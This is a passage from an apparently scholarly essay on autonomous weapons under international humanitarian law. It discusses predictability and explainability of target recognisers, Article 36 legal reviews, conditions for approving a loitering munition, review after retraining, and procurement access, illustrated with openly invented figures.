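The network on the desert road, by contrast, can be predictable even if nobody fully understands it. Suppose it has watched the same traffic for a year, and the crew has learned that it flags tanks and one make of water tanker. The crew can then predict that it will flag the tanker without knowing why. Armed forces can make such a system more predictable by choosing where to use it. Kwik and Van Engers reported in *Algorithmic fog of war* that the Guardium, an Israeli unmanned ground vehicle, operated autonomously only along the border with Gaza, which is well mapped and changes little.

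Users of newer weapons can face both kinds of uncertainty. According to *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, weapons that range more widely can leave users unsure exactly where and when an attack will happen, while more complex software makes it harder to know what might trigger one. The crew of the drifting mine knows what will trigger it but not where or when, whereas someone who sends a learning swarm into a city may know none of these things.

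### Whether one property can make up for the other

According to the official summary of Holland Michel's 2020 study for UNIDIR, AI should do what people expect, and "it must do so for intelligible reasons". Spazian and colleagues, who cite the study, likewise write that human involvement in the use of force depends, in any context, on "appropriate" understandability and predictability. On their face, these statements require both properties, so a large amount of one cannot make up for a lack of the other. But how much understanding is "appropriate" might depend on how predictable the weapon is, and neither statement specifies whether it does.

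Taken literally, "must" is too strong for the person who launches a weapon. The crew on the desert road can keep the network from attacking water tankers without learning why it flags them. Wood similarly argues that if combatants can reliably predict how an older autonomous weapon will behave where they plan to use it, that may be enough for safe and responsible use, and they have no clear need to explain its "actions". But those combatants, like the pilot with a laser-guided bomb, benefit from engineers who understand the design. Wood's argument therefore applies to the munition only as far as trials can replace a designer's knowledge.

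The demand for intelligible reasons is easier to defend after a strike. *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*, a short outline of the study, says that it considers the roles of predictability and understandability before, during and after use. Spazian and colleagues conclude from the study that people must afterwards establish why the system behaved as it did and whether those responsible had reasonably anticipated the effects. Good test results help establish only whether the effects were reasonably anticipated.

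An unpredictable weapon is much harder to excuse on the grounds that people understand it. Someone who releases a drifting mine can explain every part of it and still not know whose ship it will sink. Understanding helps only by suggesting a restriction, such as the one-hour limit, that makes the effects foreseeable. A very general understanding may not help even that much. Spazian and colleagues point out that all autonomous systems fail, and that knowing this might count as a basis for anticipating harm even when nobody can say when or how it will occur. That knowledge could matter to a court, but a commander cannot use it to decide where the weapon should be allowed to operate.

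### Whether readable models are less accurate

People would seldom need to weigh predictability against understandability if readable models made no more mistakes than opaque ones, but many engineers assume that readable models make more. Hammann and Wouters (2025), for example, write that the most accurate machine-learning models are usually not very explainable. A plausible reason is that a large network can use faint combinations of thousands of features, which helps it classify difficult cases but leaves no short rule to read.

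In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin calls it a myth that models must be less accurate to be easier to understand. DARPA's announcement of its explainable AI programme included a chart in which accuracy falls as explainability rises. Rudin points out that the chart is not based on data and that its axes have no units.

Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tabular data. American courts use a commercial program called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, but a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts equally well. Rudin also worked on forecasting failures in New York's electrical grid, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The researchers gained much more by reading their models,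 which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, and the readable models ended up the most accurate.

Later work mostly supports this. A study described in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, compared readable and opaque models on nearly 100 datasets on subjects such as pricing, bankruptcy and medical diagnosis. The readable models were at least as accurate as the opaque ones on almost 70% of the datasets and less accurate on the rest.

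Photographs differ from tables because the brightness of a single pixel means nothing by itself, whereas a column such as "age" does. Crook, Schlüter and Speith reply to Rudin in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2023) that engineers spent decades writing features for image recognition by hand and never got adequate results. Networks that learned their own features then did far better. Almost anyone can recognise a tank, but nobody has managed to describe how in terms of pixels. Kwik and Van Engers expect weapons designers to turn to opaque models for the same reason, since perception is the hardest task for automated weapons.

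Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, but holds that designers can still build some forms of it into a network without losing accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin wrote with colleagues, goes further and states that interpretable models can solve even the most difficult vision benchmarks. Whether this is true depends on what counts as interpretable. One approach is to compare a new case with stored examples. Such a recogniser might match part of a vehicle to the gun barrel in a training photograph. If the part is really a front loader, a tester can see the mistake at once, which is an advantage over a heat map. But a neural network still computes how alike the two pictures are, and nobody can interpret that computation. Success on a benchmark, which is a fixed collection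 of pictures, is also weak evidence of how a model will perform in snow or against camouflage.

Rudin also argues more generally that many different models perform almost equally well on most tasks, so at least one of them is probably simple. The argument is named after *Rashomon*, a film in which several witnesses give different accounts of one event. Crook and colleagues object that Rudin has not shown that the set of good models is usually large, or that a large set must contain a simple one. Finding a simple model could also take impractically long. There is no known fast general method for finding even the best decision tree.

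One proposal is to add time to the trade-off. A team with a fixed deadline may have to choose between accuracy and readability, but with more time it can often improve both. A fair comparison would also require the team to spend as long studying the opaque model as it would have spent building the readable one. This seems the best account of the dispute. Rudin is largely right about tabular data. For images, requiring a fully readable model will probably reduce accuracy, but the size of the loss depends on the task and on how hard anyone has tried to avoid it.

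### How the law ranks performance and explainability

Kwik and Van Engers ask in *Performance or Explainability?* (2023) what IHL requires when a state can't have as much of both as it would like. They conclude that the law sets a minimum for each, and that once a weapon meets both minimums, performance should come first. In symbols, with *P* for performance and *X* for explainability, a state should choose the model with

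the highest *P*, provided that *P* ≥ *P*ₘᵢₙ and *X* ≥ *X*ₘᵢₙ

According to the Asser Institute (2024), a research centre for international law in The Hague, a weapon with lower performance makes more errors, while one with lower explainability makes it harder to hold its users legally accountable. Kwik and Van Engers draw on rules such as the ban on indiscriminate weapons and the duty to minimise the risk to civilians.

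Suppose three recognisers score 99, 97 and 94 out of 100 for performance, and 2, 5 and 9 out of 10 for explainability. If the minimums are 95 and 4, the state should choose the second, because the first is too opaque and the third makes too many mistakes. If the minimum for explainability, *X*ₘᵢₙ, falls to 2, the state should choose the first. Choosing the best performer among the systems that meet both minimums is sensible, because a better explanation of a mistake does not save the people it kills. But the choice in this example depends on *X*ₘᵢₙ, and there is no agreed unit of explainability in which a lawyer could state it.

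Performance is also hard to measure, because a recogniser performs differently in different conditions. Kwik and Van Engers acknowledged in their earlier article that users need reason to believe that test results will hold up on real inputs. A state that ranks models by their test scores alone could apply the rule faithfully and still choose the weapon that harms more civilians.

### Choosing between two recognisers

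Suppose an army has to choose one of two recognisers for its loitering munition. The testers report these (invented) rates of false alarms:

| Recogniser | In tested conditions | Outside them |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 1% | 8% |
| Readable | 2% | 3% |

Let *q* be the share of the munition's encounters with civilian vehicles that fall outside the tested conditions. The average false-alarm rates, in per cent, are then

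opaque: 1 × (1 − *q*) + 8*q* = 1 + 7*q*

readable: 2 × (1 − *q*) + 3*q* = 2 + *q*

The two recognisers have the same false-alarm rate when 1 + 7*q* = 2 + *q*, which gives *q* = 1/6, or about 17%. If 5% of encounters fall outside the tested conditions, the opaque recogniser is better, with 1.35% false alarms against 2.05% for the readable one. If 30% do, the readable one is better, with 2.3% against 3.1%.

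Wrongly choosing the opaque recogniser does more harm than wrongly choosing the readable one. If every encounter falls within the tested conditions, the readable recogniser produces one more false alarm per 100 civilian vehicles than the opaque one. If every encounter falls outside them, the opaque recogniser produces five more than the readable one. An army with no estimate of *q* should therefore prefer the readable recogniser.

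Even an army with a fairly confident estimate may have reason to. Suppose planners think there is an 85% chance that *q* is 5%, and a 15% chance that early snow will put every encounter outside the tested conditions. Their average value of *q* is

0.85 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 1 ≈ 0.19

which is above one sixth. The readable recogniser has the lower expected number of false alarms, though the planners think it quite likely that the opaque one will do better.

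*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that people's ability to anticipate indicators such as a system's performance and safety should take priority over performance itself. This would favour the readable recogniser more often. Its error rate changes by only one percentage point between the two sets of conditions, while the opaque one's changes by seven, so the readable one is more technically predictable. But if the army can be sure of staying within the tested conditions, it doesn't need that steadiness, and following the argument would mean accepting twice as many false alarms.

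The army could also install both recognisers and let the munition attack only when they agree. The false-alarm rate could then be no higher than the lower of the two recognisers' rates in each set of conditions, which is 1% inside and 3% outside. However, the munition would probably miss more tanks. If each recogniser finds 95% of tanks, the pair might find only 90%, and an infantry company waiting to cross a road might prefer the extra false alarms. The calculations above leave out missed tanks, and including them could change the choice.

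### Why testers know *q* least well

With enough flights, testers can put fairly tight bounds on error rates in tested conditions. Error rates outside those conditions are harder to measure, because they cover every condition that nobody has tried. The break-even point depends heavily on them. If the opaque recogniser's error rate outside tested conditions were 20% instead of 8%, the break-even point would fall from one sixth to one eighteenth. If the rate were 4%, the break-even point would rise to one half.

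Range tests cannot measure *q*, because it depends on the conditions of a future war rather than on the recogniser. Those conditions are where and in which months the army fights, and whether the enemy deliberately tries to confuse the munition.

The army could try to measure *q* after the war begins. If 20 of the first 100 encounters fall outside the tested conditions, and the encounters are independent, the 95% interval for *q* runs from about 13% to 29%. That includes one sixth, so the count doesn't show which recogniser is better. By the time the army has counted enough encounters, the season or the front may have changed.

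It is also hard to estimate *q*, the share of encounters that fall outside the tested conditions, because conditions that look the same to people may differ in ways that affect a network. Suppose the testers flew all their trials over dry, open country in early summer, and the army uses the munition over the same fields in August. The weather is still dry, so the testers put *q* at 5% to allow for the odd storm. But it is now harvest time, and tractors are raising dust, which the network treats as a sign of tanks. If a further 15% of encounters involve a dusty tractor, the real value of *q* is 20% and the army has chosen the wrong recogniser.

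### Whether tested performance should decide

*All Boxes Are Black* (2020) recounts a dilemma posed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. A cancer patient can choose an AI surgeon that cures 90% of its patients but cannot explain how it works, or a human surgeon who cures 80%. Most people would probably say that the AI surgeon should not be illegal, and the same reasoning applies to weapons. Bus passengers gain nothing from a target-recognition system that people can understand if it attacks more buses than an opaque one.

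Those who would decide by testing can add that every figure in the comparison came from tests, including the readable recogniser's 3%, which nobody could have worked out by reading its rules. If the trials covered too few conditions, the remedy is to run more trials, or to use the weapon only in places as well known as the Guardium's stretch of border. These are good arguments, and they are decisive when *q* is reliably small.

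Hinton's example, however, assumes that the cure rate will apply to the next patient. That is reasonable in a hospital where one month's patients resemble the last month's and nobody is trying to make the surgeon fail. A commander often has no such assurance. Wood and Rebera explain that an opaque weapon makes the problem worse because its users may not know which mistakes could occur, or why, and so cannot limit its deployment to avoid them. An engineer who knew about the dust would have had a reason to keep the munition away from the harvest, but the test results gave the army none.

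In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) takes something of a middle position, arguing that people need to be able to explain decisions but can do so even with the support of an opaque system, if the AI has the right role. The argument fits autonomous munitions imperfectly because they do more than support a decision. Still, the commander who orders a launch makes a decision, and could explain it by pointing to good results in matching conditions. But someone has to know which conditions need to match, and in August the dust was different even though the season and terrain were the same.

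Before an attack, understanding is therefore most valuable for showing where the test results stop applying. It cannot replace the tests, because an engineer who suspects dust still needs trials to find out how many false alarms it causes. It also does not have to come from a readable model. Suppose the army uses the months it would have needed to build the readable recogniser to study the opaque one instead, discovers the problem with dust, and stops launching over farmland during the harvest. If this brings *q* back from 20% to 5%, the opaque recogniser's false-alarm rate falls from 2.4% to 1.35%, below the 2.05% that the readable one would have had. The army would still need new trials to check that dust was the only thing the network had got wrong.

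## Legal review of a weapon that reviewers cannot see into

After an army picks a recogniser for its munition, a lawyer must still decide whether the army may legally use the weapon. The lawyer usually has to decide before the war starts, using other people's test reports, and the decision must cover places where nobody has flown the munition. A neural network makes one part of this review much harder and leaves the rest roughly unchanged.

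### What Article 36 requires, and of whom

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether the Protocol, or any other international rule that applies to them, would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts one. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, notes that this is one of the few IHL rules that apply in peacetime as well as in war. The drafters did not define "new", "weapon", "means" or "method", and states and scholars have disagreed about the scope of the duty ever since.

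More than 170 states have joined the Protocol and therefore have this duty. The United States and Israel have not joined, but both review new weapons. The United States describes its reviews as policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which would apply to states outside the treaty too. Whether it does is hard to prove because of what lawyers call the Baxter paradox. Custom develops from what states do because they believe the law requires it, and once nearly every state has joined a treaty, few remain whose conduct could show that they would accept the duty without it.

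Buchan finds a narrower duty in Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, under which states must "respect and ensure respect" for IHL. A state can hardly do that if it issues weapons without checking them. On this view, even a state outside the Protocol must check a weapon against IHL before fielding it. Unlike Article 36, this duty does not require the state to start the review while engineers are still studying the idea, or to consider the rest of international law.

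Most countries probably would not review the munition at all, opaque or not. Buchan repeats an estimate from *Keeping up with conflict*, a 2019 article in The Strategist, that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. The estimate is old, and some states may review weapons without announcing it. But even if the true number were twice as high, more than three quarters of the Protocol's parties would not conduct reviews. Ukraine told the Group of Governmental Experts in September 2026 that some states outside the Protocol have effective procedures while some parties have none, according to the United Nations transcript.

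### The order of a review

Among states that hold reviews, Buchan writes, some have standing committees, while others may convene one for a particular weapon or leave the work to a single official. Even a commander in the field may carry out a review with a legal adviser, though Buchan doubts that this would work for AI, because the two would probably lack the technical knowledge and access to the people who have it. Reviewers must understand the weapon well enough to follow its training process, test results, computer models and technical specifications, though they do not have to be engineers.

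They begin by asking whether a treaty or customary rule already bans this kind of weapon. If not, they compare it with the general rules. For the munition, the main questions would be these:

| Question | Main evidence | Does the opaque network matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Does a specific rule ban this type of weapon? | Design documents | No |
| Would it cause unnecessary suffering? | Warhead trials, medical assessments | No |
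| Would it do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment? | Environmental studies | Hardly |
| Can users direct it at a military objective and limit its effects? | Recognition trials, simulations, training records | Yes |
| Can a commander take the required precautions with it? | Trials with crews, draft instructions | Yes |

The munition raises no problem under the first three questions, and reviewers could answer them quickly without knowing that it contained a neural network. It carries a single warhead, so it is not a cluster munition, and it flies, so it is not a landmine. Its warhead injures people in the same way as an ordinary anti-tank missile's.

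Reviewers have often left precautions and proportionality to commanders, because both depend on the particular attack. Vestner and Rossi, in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, argue that the review of AI used in targeting has to cover the rules on targeting. This makes sense for a munition whose commander may have no chance to apply those rules after launch. The reviewer cannot decide whether a future attack will be proportionate, but can ask whether a commander would have enough information to decide.

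Vestner and Rossi assign the problem of predictability to verification and validation, the technical process of checking that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose. This generally comes before the legal review. Engineers are better placed than lawyers to calculate error rates, but a lawyer who helps to plan the trials can ask for tests that might otherwise be missed, such as testing the munition on ambulances. Letendre has drawn up lists of questions for military lawyers and robotics engineers to ask each other, so that both sides mean the same thing when they discuss whether an autonomous weapon is legal.

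Reviewers can approve the weapon, reject it, or approve it with conditions. The words "some or all" in Article 36 lead naturally to conditions, since a weapon that would be unlawful in a town may be lawful in a desert. Buchan wants reviews to keep unlawful weapons out and also to inform commanders about how they can use AI lawfully. The second aim depends on the conditions reaching the crews instead of staying in a file at the ministry.

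### Whether the law asks for an explanation

William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, asks in a June 2026 Lieber Institute article whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. If it cannot, the munition fails the legal review.

But Boothby then restates the question as one about a process whose outcome nobody can predict, and whose compliance with the rule of proportionality nobody can determine "with acceptable reliability". This is a different question, and closer to the law, which is concerned with whether users can direct a weapon and limit its effects. A process can be discriminating even if nobody can explain it. Someone who knew for certain that the munition would attack only tanks in a particular desert could direct it there without knowing why it spared tractors.

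*'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, by the organisation Article 36, proposes a separate legal requirement of explicability. The requirement would rule out some ways of building a weapon and give national reviewers a basis for examining weapons still under development. A reviewer could reject the munition because it is opaque, without showing that it was likely to hit civilians. This would make review simpler, but it could also exclude a weapon that hits fewer civilians than the one the army already has.

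Under existing law, opacity matters mainly because it weakens the evidence from testing. Boothby asks whether good test results are enough if the system may be reaching the right answers for the wrong reasons and may later apply the same logic with disastrous consequences.

### How opacity weakens a forecast

Holland Michel's 2020 study for UNIDIR addresses this problem. According to UNIDIR's press release, it was unclear how far compliance with existing law depends on predictability and understandability. One can reconstruct an argument about legal review from the study's stated position that AI must act "for intelligible reasons" and from what UNIDIR (2021) later reported about failures that tests do not reveal:

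1. A legal review is a forecast of a weapon's effects in the circumstances in which a state intends to use it.
2. Tests cover only some of those circumstances, and a weapon may perform differently in the others.
3. To extend the results to untested circumstances, reviewers need to know why the weapon acts as it does.
4. An opaque weapon denies them this knowledge.
5. So reviewers cannot adequately forecast the effects of an opaque weapon.

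A review is a forecast because Article 36 concerns what the law "would" prohibit. There is also little doubt that testing has limits. The claim that opacity prevents reviewers from knowing any causes is too strong, since engineers can sometimes discover that a network relies on dust. But the argument depends mostly on the third claim, that nobody can extend test results without knowing the causes behind them.

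An example shows what is right about that claim. Suppose the munition did well in trials in early summer, and reviewers can think of two explanations. The network may recognise tracks and turrets, or it may react to the dust that moving tanks raise. On either explanation, 99% of its attacks in early summer would hit armoured vehicles. In August, when tractors raise dust as well, the figure would be 97% if it recognises tracks and turrets but only 60% if it reacts to dust (all of these numbers are invented). Reviewers with no reason to prefer either explanation would forecast for August

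0.5 × 97% + 0.5 × 60% = 78.5%

Another 10,000 flights in early summer would not change this forecast, because both explanations predict the same results for those flights. The reviewers need evidence that separates the two. Testers could take pictures of parked tractors and edit dust into them. Suppose a network that recognises tracks and turrets would reject 95% of these tractors, and one that reacts to dust would reject 30%. If the munition's network rejects three different tractors in a row, the odds that it recognises tracks and turrets rise from even to

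(0.95 / 0.30)³ ≈ 32 to 1

and the forecast for August rises to about 96%.

The testers did this without looking inside the network, so reviewers do not strictly need to know how the weapon works. They do need a reason to think that untested conditions resemble the tested ones in the ways that matter, and a well-chosen experiment can sometimes provide one.

This weakens the argument but does not defeat it. The 96% figure holds only if the reviewers have thought of every explanation. If the network reacts to the length of shadows, both of their explanations are wrong, and the forecast could be badly wrong in October. Nobody can list everything that might set off the munition, as the designer of the ship's gun could for that gun.

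### What test results can support

Reviewers have always relied on test results for weapons whose workings they could not explain. A lawyer who approves a new artillery shell, for example, does not check the equations for its flight. The evidence Buchan lists includes ballistics data, laboratory studies and health assessments.

Not knowing how a weapon works does not by itself prevent reviewers from assessing it, but they then need better evidence that the tests resemble the intended use. Reviewers who cannot predict where a shell will land can rely on an engineer, who can calculate its landing point at 15 kilometres if it lands where it should at 10 and 20. Nobody can calculate what an opaque autonomous munition will do in August from what it did in June. Medical evidence is a better precedent for such a weapon. Doctors may know from past cases how often a blast of a certain strength damages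 people's lungs without being able to say why one person survived and another did not. Reviewers can reasonably use such figures, mainly because human lungs are much the same everywhere, but battlefields vary far more.

The reviewers' task is also easier because they assess only the intended use. Boothby writes that they need not consider circumstances in which the state does not mean to use the weapon, but must give further advice if those intentions change. If the army never plans to fly the munition in snow, the lack of winter trials does not matter. However, the army writes the description of the intended use, and may write it broadly. For example, "temperate farmland" includes farmland during harvest, even if nobody considered harvest conditions.

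Negotiators in Geneva debated a similar point in September 2026. The draft that the ICRC had endorsed in August called for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments". A later version dropped "variable", and Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security objected that states could then test a weapon in a narrow range of settings unlike those in which they used it. They suggested "representative and anticipated" environments instead, according to the United Nations transcript. Their wording suits legal reviewers better than either draft, because varied trials can still leave out the place where the army intends to fight.

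The best answer to the argument from opacity is to approve the weapon only for specified conditions. If reviewers forbid the munition's use in snow, they do not have to predict what it will do there. They need to predict only how it will behave in conditions close to those of the trials, where the evidence is good. Someone must still decide which differences from the trials matter, so the problem does not disappear entirely. But opacity usually limits the uses that reviewers can approve, and seldom prevents approval altogether.

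Boothby reaches a somewhat similar position by considering trust. Requiring complete trustworthiness would prevent states from buying a system that fell slightly short, so Boothby expects them to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree. National policy would set the level required for each use, and testers would measure whether a system reaches it. A decision to use a nuclear weapon might require ten out of ten. This is a realistic view of what states will do, but nobody has yet defined what one point on this scale would mean.

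Boothby also wants testers to have a complete list of the factors that can make an AI system go wrong, including bias, hacking, corrupted software and deception by the AI itself. No one can guarantee that such a list is complete for a neural network. A reviewer could more usefully ask testers to list the causes they looked for and the conditions they did not test.

Boothby adds that people can learn promptly from a human error, but may discover the cause of an AI error too late or not at all. A reviewer can allow for this by deciding beforehand what the army must do after an unexplained mistake.

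### Conditions for the loitering munition

Suppose the testers flew the munition over dry, open country between May and July, in the middle of the day, with few civilian vehicles about. It did well, but they found that it sometimes attacks tractors that trail dust. A reviewer might approve it on these conditions:

- **Place and season.** Crews may launch it only over dry, open country without settlements, from 1 May to 31 July, between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. They may not launch it while farm machinery is working in the square.
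- **Area and time.** The square may be no larger than 4 by 4 kilometres, and the flight no longer than 30 minutes.
- **Check before launch.** The crew must observe the whole square during the preceding hour and count the civilian vehicles. If there are more than the instructions allow, it may not launch.
- **Protected vehicles.** The commander may not order a launch if there is reason to believe that armoured ambulances or peacekeepers' vehicles are in the square or will enter it.
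- **Supervision.** An operator must watch the video throughout and cancel any dive at an object that is not clearly an armoured vehicle. The munition must disarm itself if the radio link fails.
- **Records.** The munition must transmit its pictures and scores until impact, and the army must keep them.
- **Software.** The approval covers one numbered version of the network.
- **Mistakes.** After an attack on a civilian vehicle, every unit must stop using the munition until the reviewer has seen the testers' findings.
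- **Expiry.** The approval ends after one year.

A crew can check most of these conditions with a calendar, a map and a reconnaissance drone. No crew could apply a rule that the munition may be used only "in conditions similar to its training data", although that rule would sound more cautious.

The date limits are useful even though nobody has shown that the network depends on the date. If the testers had never discovered the dust problem, the 31 July limit would still have kept the munition away from the main harvest. Limits that copy the conditions of the trials can protect against causes nobody has thought of, unlike limits based on the testers' theories. The protection is imperfect because farmers also raise dust when they cut hay in June.

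The army would probably object most to the rule about the radio link. The munition is designed to carry on without a link, and the army may have bought it because the enemy jams radios. Engineers can still add the disarming function if the review takes place during development, and they can find out how often jamming would waste a flight. After delivery, the reviewer may have to choose between rejecting the munition and allowing attacks that nobody can stop. The reviewer might reasonably waive the condition for an empty desert but insist on it near farms.

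The conditions also leave the army without the munition for nine months of the year. To use it in winter, the army would have to run winter trials and bring the results back to the reviewer. The trials would be expensive, but requiring them makes the army, which wants to use the weapon, pay for the missing evidence instead of leaving the people in the square to bear the risk.

### When a change calls for a new review

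An approval for one version of the network may not last long, because developers keep changing AI. *The weapon that changes after you field it*, a note by British barristers at Pump Court Chambers, observes that reviews used to have a clear end point because the rifle or missile that went to war was the one the reviewers had assessed. Goussac and Boulanin (2026) write in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that Britain's Ministry of Defence now prefers to field a basic version of new equipment quickly and improve it with experience. They ask when in this process an AI capability becomes "new" under Article 36.

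The ICRC regards legal review as a continuing duty and holds that a state must review a weapon again after a modification that affects its use, The Strategist reports. In December 2025, the *Rolling Text* (2025) of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS called for legal reviews before deployment and, "as applicable", throughout a weapon's life cycle. By September 2026, the draft had a paragraph on modifications. Some delegations wanted to delete it, but Ukraine and Spain defended it as a safeguard. Ukraine argued that it did not duplicate the paragraph on new weapons, because it dealt with changes to weapons that states already had.

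The draft called for a new review when a change had a "substantial" impact on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Belgium, Mexico and others had concerns about that word. The United Kingdom proposed "material" because it is more familiar in legal review, and Mozambique thought it would be clearer. The United Nations transcript records little more of their reasoning, but the choice could matter for a neural network. "Substantial" suggests that the impact must be large, whereas even a small impact can be material if it would alter the legal conclusion.

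Suppose the developers retrain the munition's network to deal with dust. Testers show the old and new versions 3,000 pictures of tractors and 3,000 of ambulances, and count how many score 0.90 or more:

| Version | Tractors | Ambulances | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 40 | 3 | 43 |
| New | 31 | 12 | 43 |

The total number of errors is the same, so a developer could argue that the change had no substantial impact. A lawyer should still call the change material, because the new version mistakes 12 ambulances for targets, up from 3, and the law gives ambulances special protection. The difference is unlikely to be luck. If both versions were equally likely to make this mistake and the errors were independent, a split of 12 to 3 or worse against the new version would occur less than 2% of the time.

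Neither word helps a state discover such a change. An engineer who raises the speed limit on the ship's gun from 200 to 250 metres per second knows which objects it will now ignore, but one who retrains a network doesn't know what else has changed until someone tests it. A state with an opaque weapon therefore has to run tests to find out whether the weapon needs a review. The safest rule is to test the weapon after every change to the weights and use the results to decide whether the reviewer must look again.

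Suppose developers want to retrain a weapon's network every week on pictures from the latest flights. A reviewer cannot hold a full review each time, but could approve in advance a fixed set of tests with separate error limits for ambulances, buses and tractors. A version that stays within every limit could go to the units immediately, and any other would need a new review. The testers would have to keep their pictures secret and replace them regularly, or the developers might end up training the network to pass the tests. Small changes could also add up, so the testers should compare each version with the one the reviewer originally approved as well as with last week's.

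A legal review that relies on testing would not work for a munition that keeps learning in flight, because nobody could test the new version before it attacked. Lundgren and Wood's doubts about testing such weapons apply equally to reviewing them. A reviewer could perhaps approve one if the learning affected only something harmless, such as how the munition saves fuel, and engineers could show that it did not influence the choice of targets.

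A weapon's effects may also change when its software has not. If civilians near the front start bolting steel plates to their vans, the munition may begin to attack the vans. Paragraphs about modifications do not cover this. Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security wanted the draft to refer to "continued" compliance with international law, which is the right emphasis, but they too were discussing modified weapons. An expiry date is a simpler solution. So is Boothby's rule that a change in the intended circumstances calls for new advice, although it works only if someone notices the change.

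### Procurement as the point of access

Reviewers need the manufacturer's help for nearly all of this review, and the state has the most power to demand it before signing the contract. Goussac and Boulanin argue that states can use procurement to turn general commitments about military AI into specifications that a supplier has to meet. The contract determines what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who answers for particular failures. Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states consider these commitments when they first write their requirements, because the commitments are harder to add later.

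They also want states to publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, documentation and test procedures. A clause that the munition "shall be predictable" would be almost useless, since the buyer could not show that the supplier had broken it. The buyer could instead require the supplier to:

- let the buyer's testers run any pictures they choose through the network, and see every score as well as the final decision
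- disclose where, when and in what weather the training photographs were taken, and how many show each type of vehicle
- hand over the results of all trials, including those the munition failed
- announce every change to the network before delivering it, and keep the old versions available for comparison
- help to investigate wrongful attacks, and correct the faults that come to light

With the list of training photographs, the munition's reviewer could have noticed, without interpreting any of the model's weights, that almost all of the photographs came from dry country in summer, and asked for trials on wet ground and during the harvest.

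Even a reviewer who receives the entire network cannot read it, so the buyer also needs people who can test it. Goussac and Boulanin say that states cannot simply accept a supplier's assurances and must have their own experts or use outside evaluators they trust. They give the example of Britain's AI Model Arena, a trial platform launched in November 2025 that compares AI models against the defence ministry's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. The US defence department's plan for responsible AI calls for standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring, and what happens if the department cannot use a system in line with its ethical principles.

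It is uncertain how much of this will survive the pressure to buy quickly. In January 2026, the US Secretary of War ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force. Goussac and Boulanin find that public documents do not resolve the conflict between fast purchasing and thorough legal, safety and ethical review. Britain's new procurement model allows at most three years for digital programmes, without specifying how commitments on responsible AI fit in. Faster purchasing could also help reviewers. If engineers and buyers meet every week, a lawyer who attends can raise a problem while it is still cheap to fix. But Goussac and Boulanin warn that close cooperation can also let companies shape what the military thinks it needs.

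Bruun and Goussac (2026) warn in *Collaboration without over-reliance* that states, which increasingly want military AI to be "lawful by design", may come to rely too heavily on industry to make it so. A manufacturer can build in a limit on the munition's flight time, but it does not know where the army will fight or how many tractors will be there. The duty under Article 36 also belongs to the state, so a manufacturer's certificate can be part of the evidence but cannot replace the review.

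Manufacturers may resist such access to protect their secrets. War on the Rocks (2025) suggests a compromise in which a system stays closed to the general market but trusted government partners can audit it under strict contractual safeguards. That would be enough for a legal review, which does not require publication. According to the UN transcript, Türkiye said shortly before the Group adopted its report in September 2026 that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data. That position is compatible with such audits, because a state could keep both from other governments and still insist that its own reviewers see them.

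Legal review is harder for a small state that buys a finished munition from abroad. The state may be one of thirty customers, with no say over the design and no test range, and the exporting government may forbid the manufacturer to disclose the training data. Article 36 covers acquisition as well as development, so the buyer must still judge for itself whether the weapon is lawful. It could join other customers in demanding access and paying for trials, as long as the trials included each country's terrain and civilian vehicles. If the manufacturer refuses, the buyer can still test how the munition behaves and approve it only for the few conditions in which it has observed enough flights.

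## Deciding how much is enough for a given mission

After a reviewer has approved a weapon, a commander still has to decide whether it is predictable enough for a given mission. It can be reckless to accept an error rate near a town that would be tolerable on the open sea. The decision also depends on the people using the weapon, who rarely understand it fully and may trust it too much or too little.

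### A ship at sea and a road near a town

A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last 5 kilometres to the ship in about 17 seconds, so a crew that spent ten seconds checking each target would have little time left to shoot. The ship's gun fires only at objects that are fast, close and heading for the ship, which rules out almost everything civilian. An airliner may be fast enough to set off the gun, but it would rarely come that close while flying towards the ship.

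The loitering munition has a much harder task if it looks for tanks on farmland near a town:

| | Ship's gun | Munition near a town |
|---|---|---|
| Time to act | About 17 seconds | Minutes to hours |
| Civilians nearby | Usually few | Many, on the same roads |
| Target | A fast object heading for the ship | A vehicle that may look like a civilian one |
| Chance to abort | A few seconds | Up to half an hour of searching and 20 seconds of diving, if the radio link holds |
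| Cost of holding fire | Possibly the ship | Usually a missed opportunity |

A simple calculation shows how far apart the two missions are. Let *p* be the chance that an object is a real threat, *L* the number of deaths if it is real and nobody fires, and *H* the number if it is harmless and somebody does. Firing leads to fewer expected deaths when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *L*)

If a missile would kill 200 sailors and a mistaken shot would kill two aircrew, shooting minimizes expected deaths when the probability that the target is a missile is above 2/202, or about 1%. If a tank that escapes would later kill one soldier on average, and a mistaken strike would kill 30 bus passengers, the threshold is 30/31, or about 97%. No single threshold could suit both missions. However, commanders may not simply apply this formula, because the law requires them to verify targets as far as feasible and to presume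 civilian status when in doubt. A 1% threshold would also let a nervous crew shoot at nearly anything.

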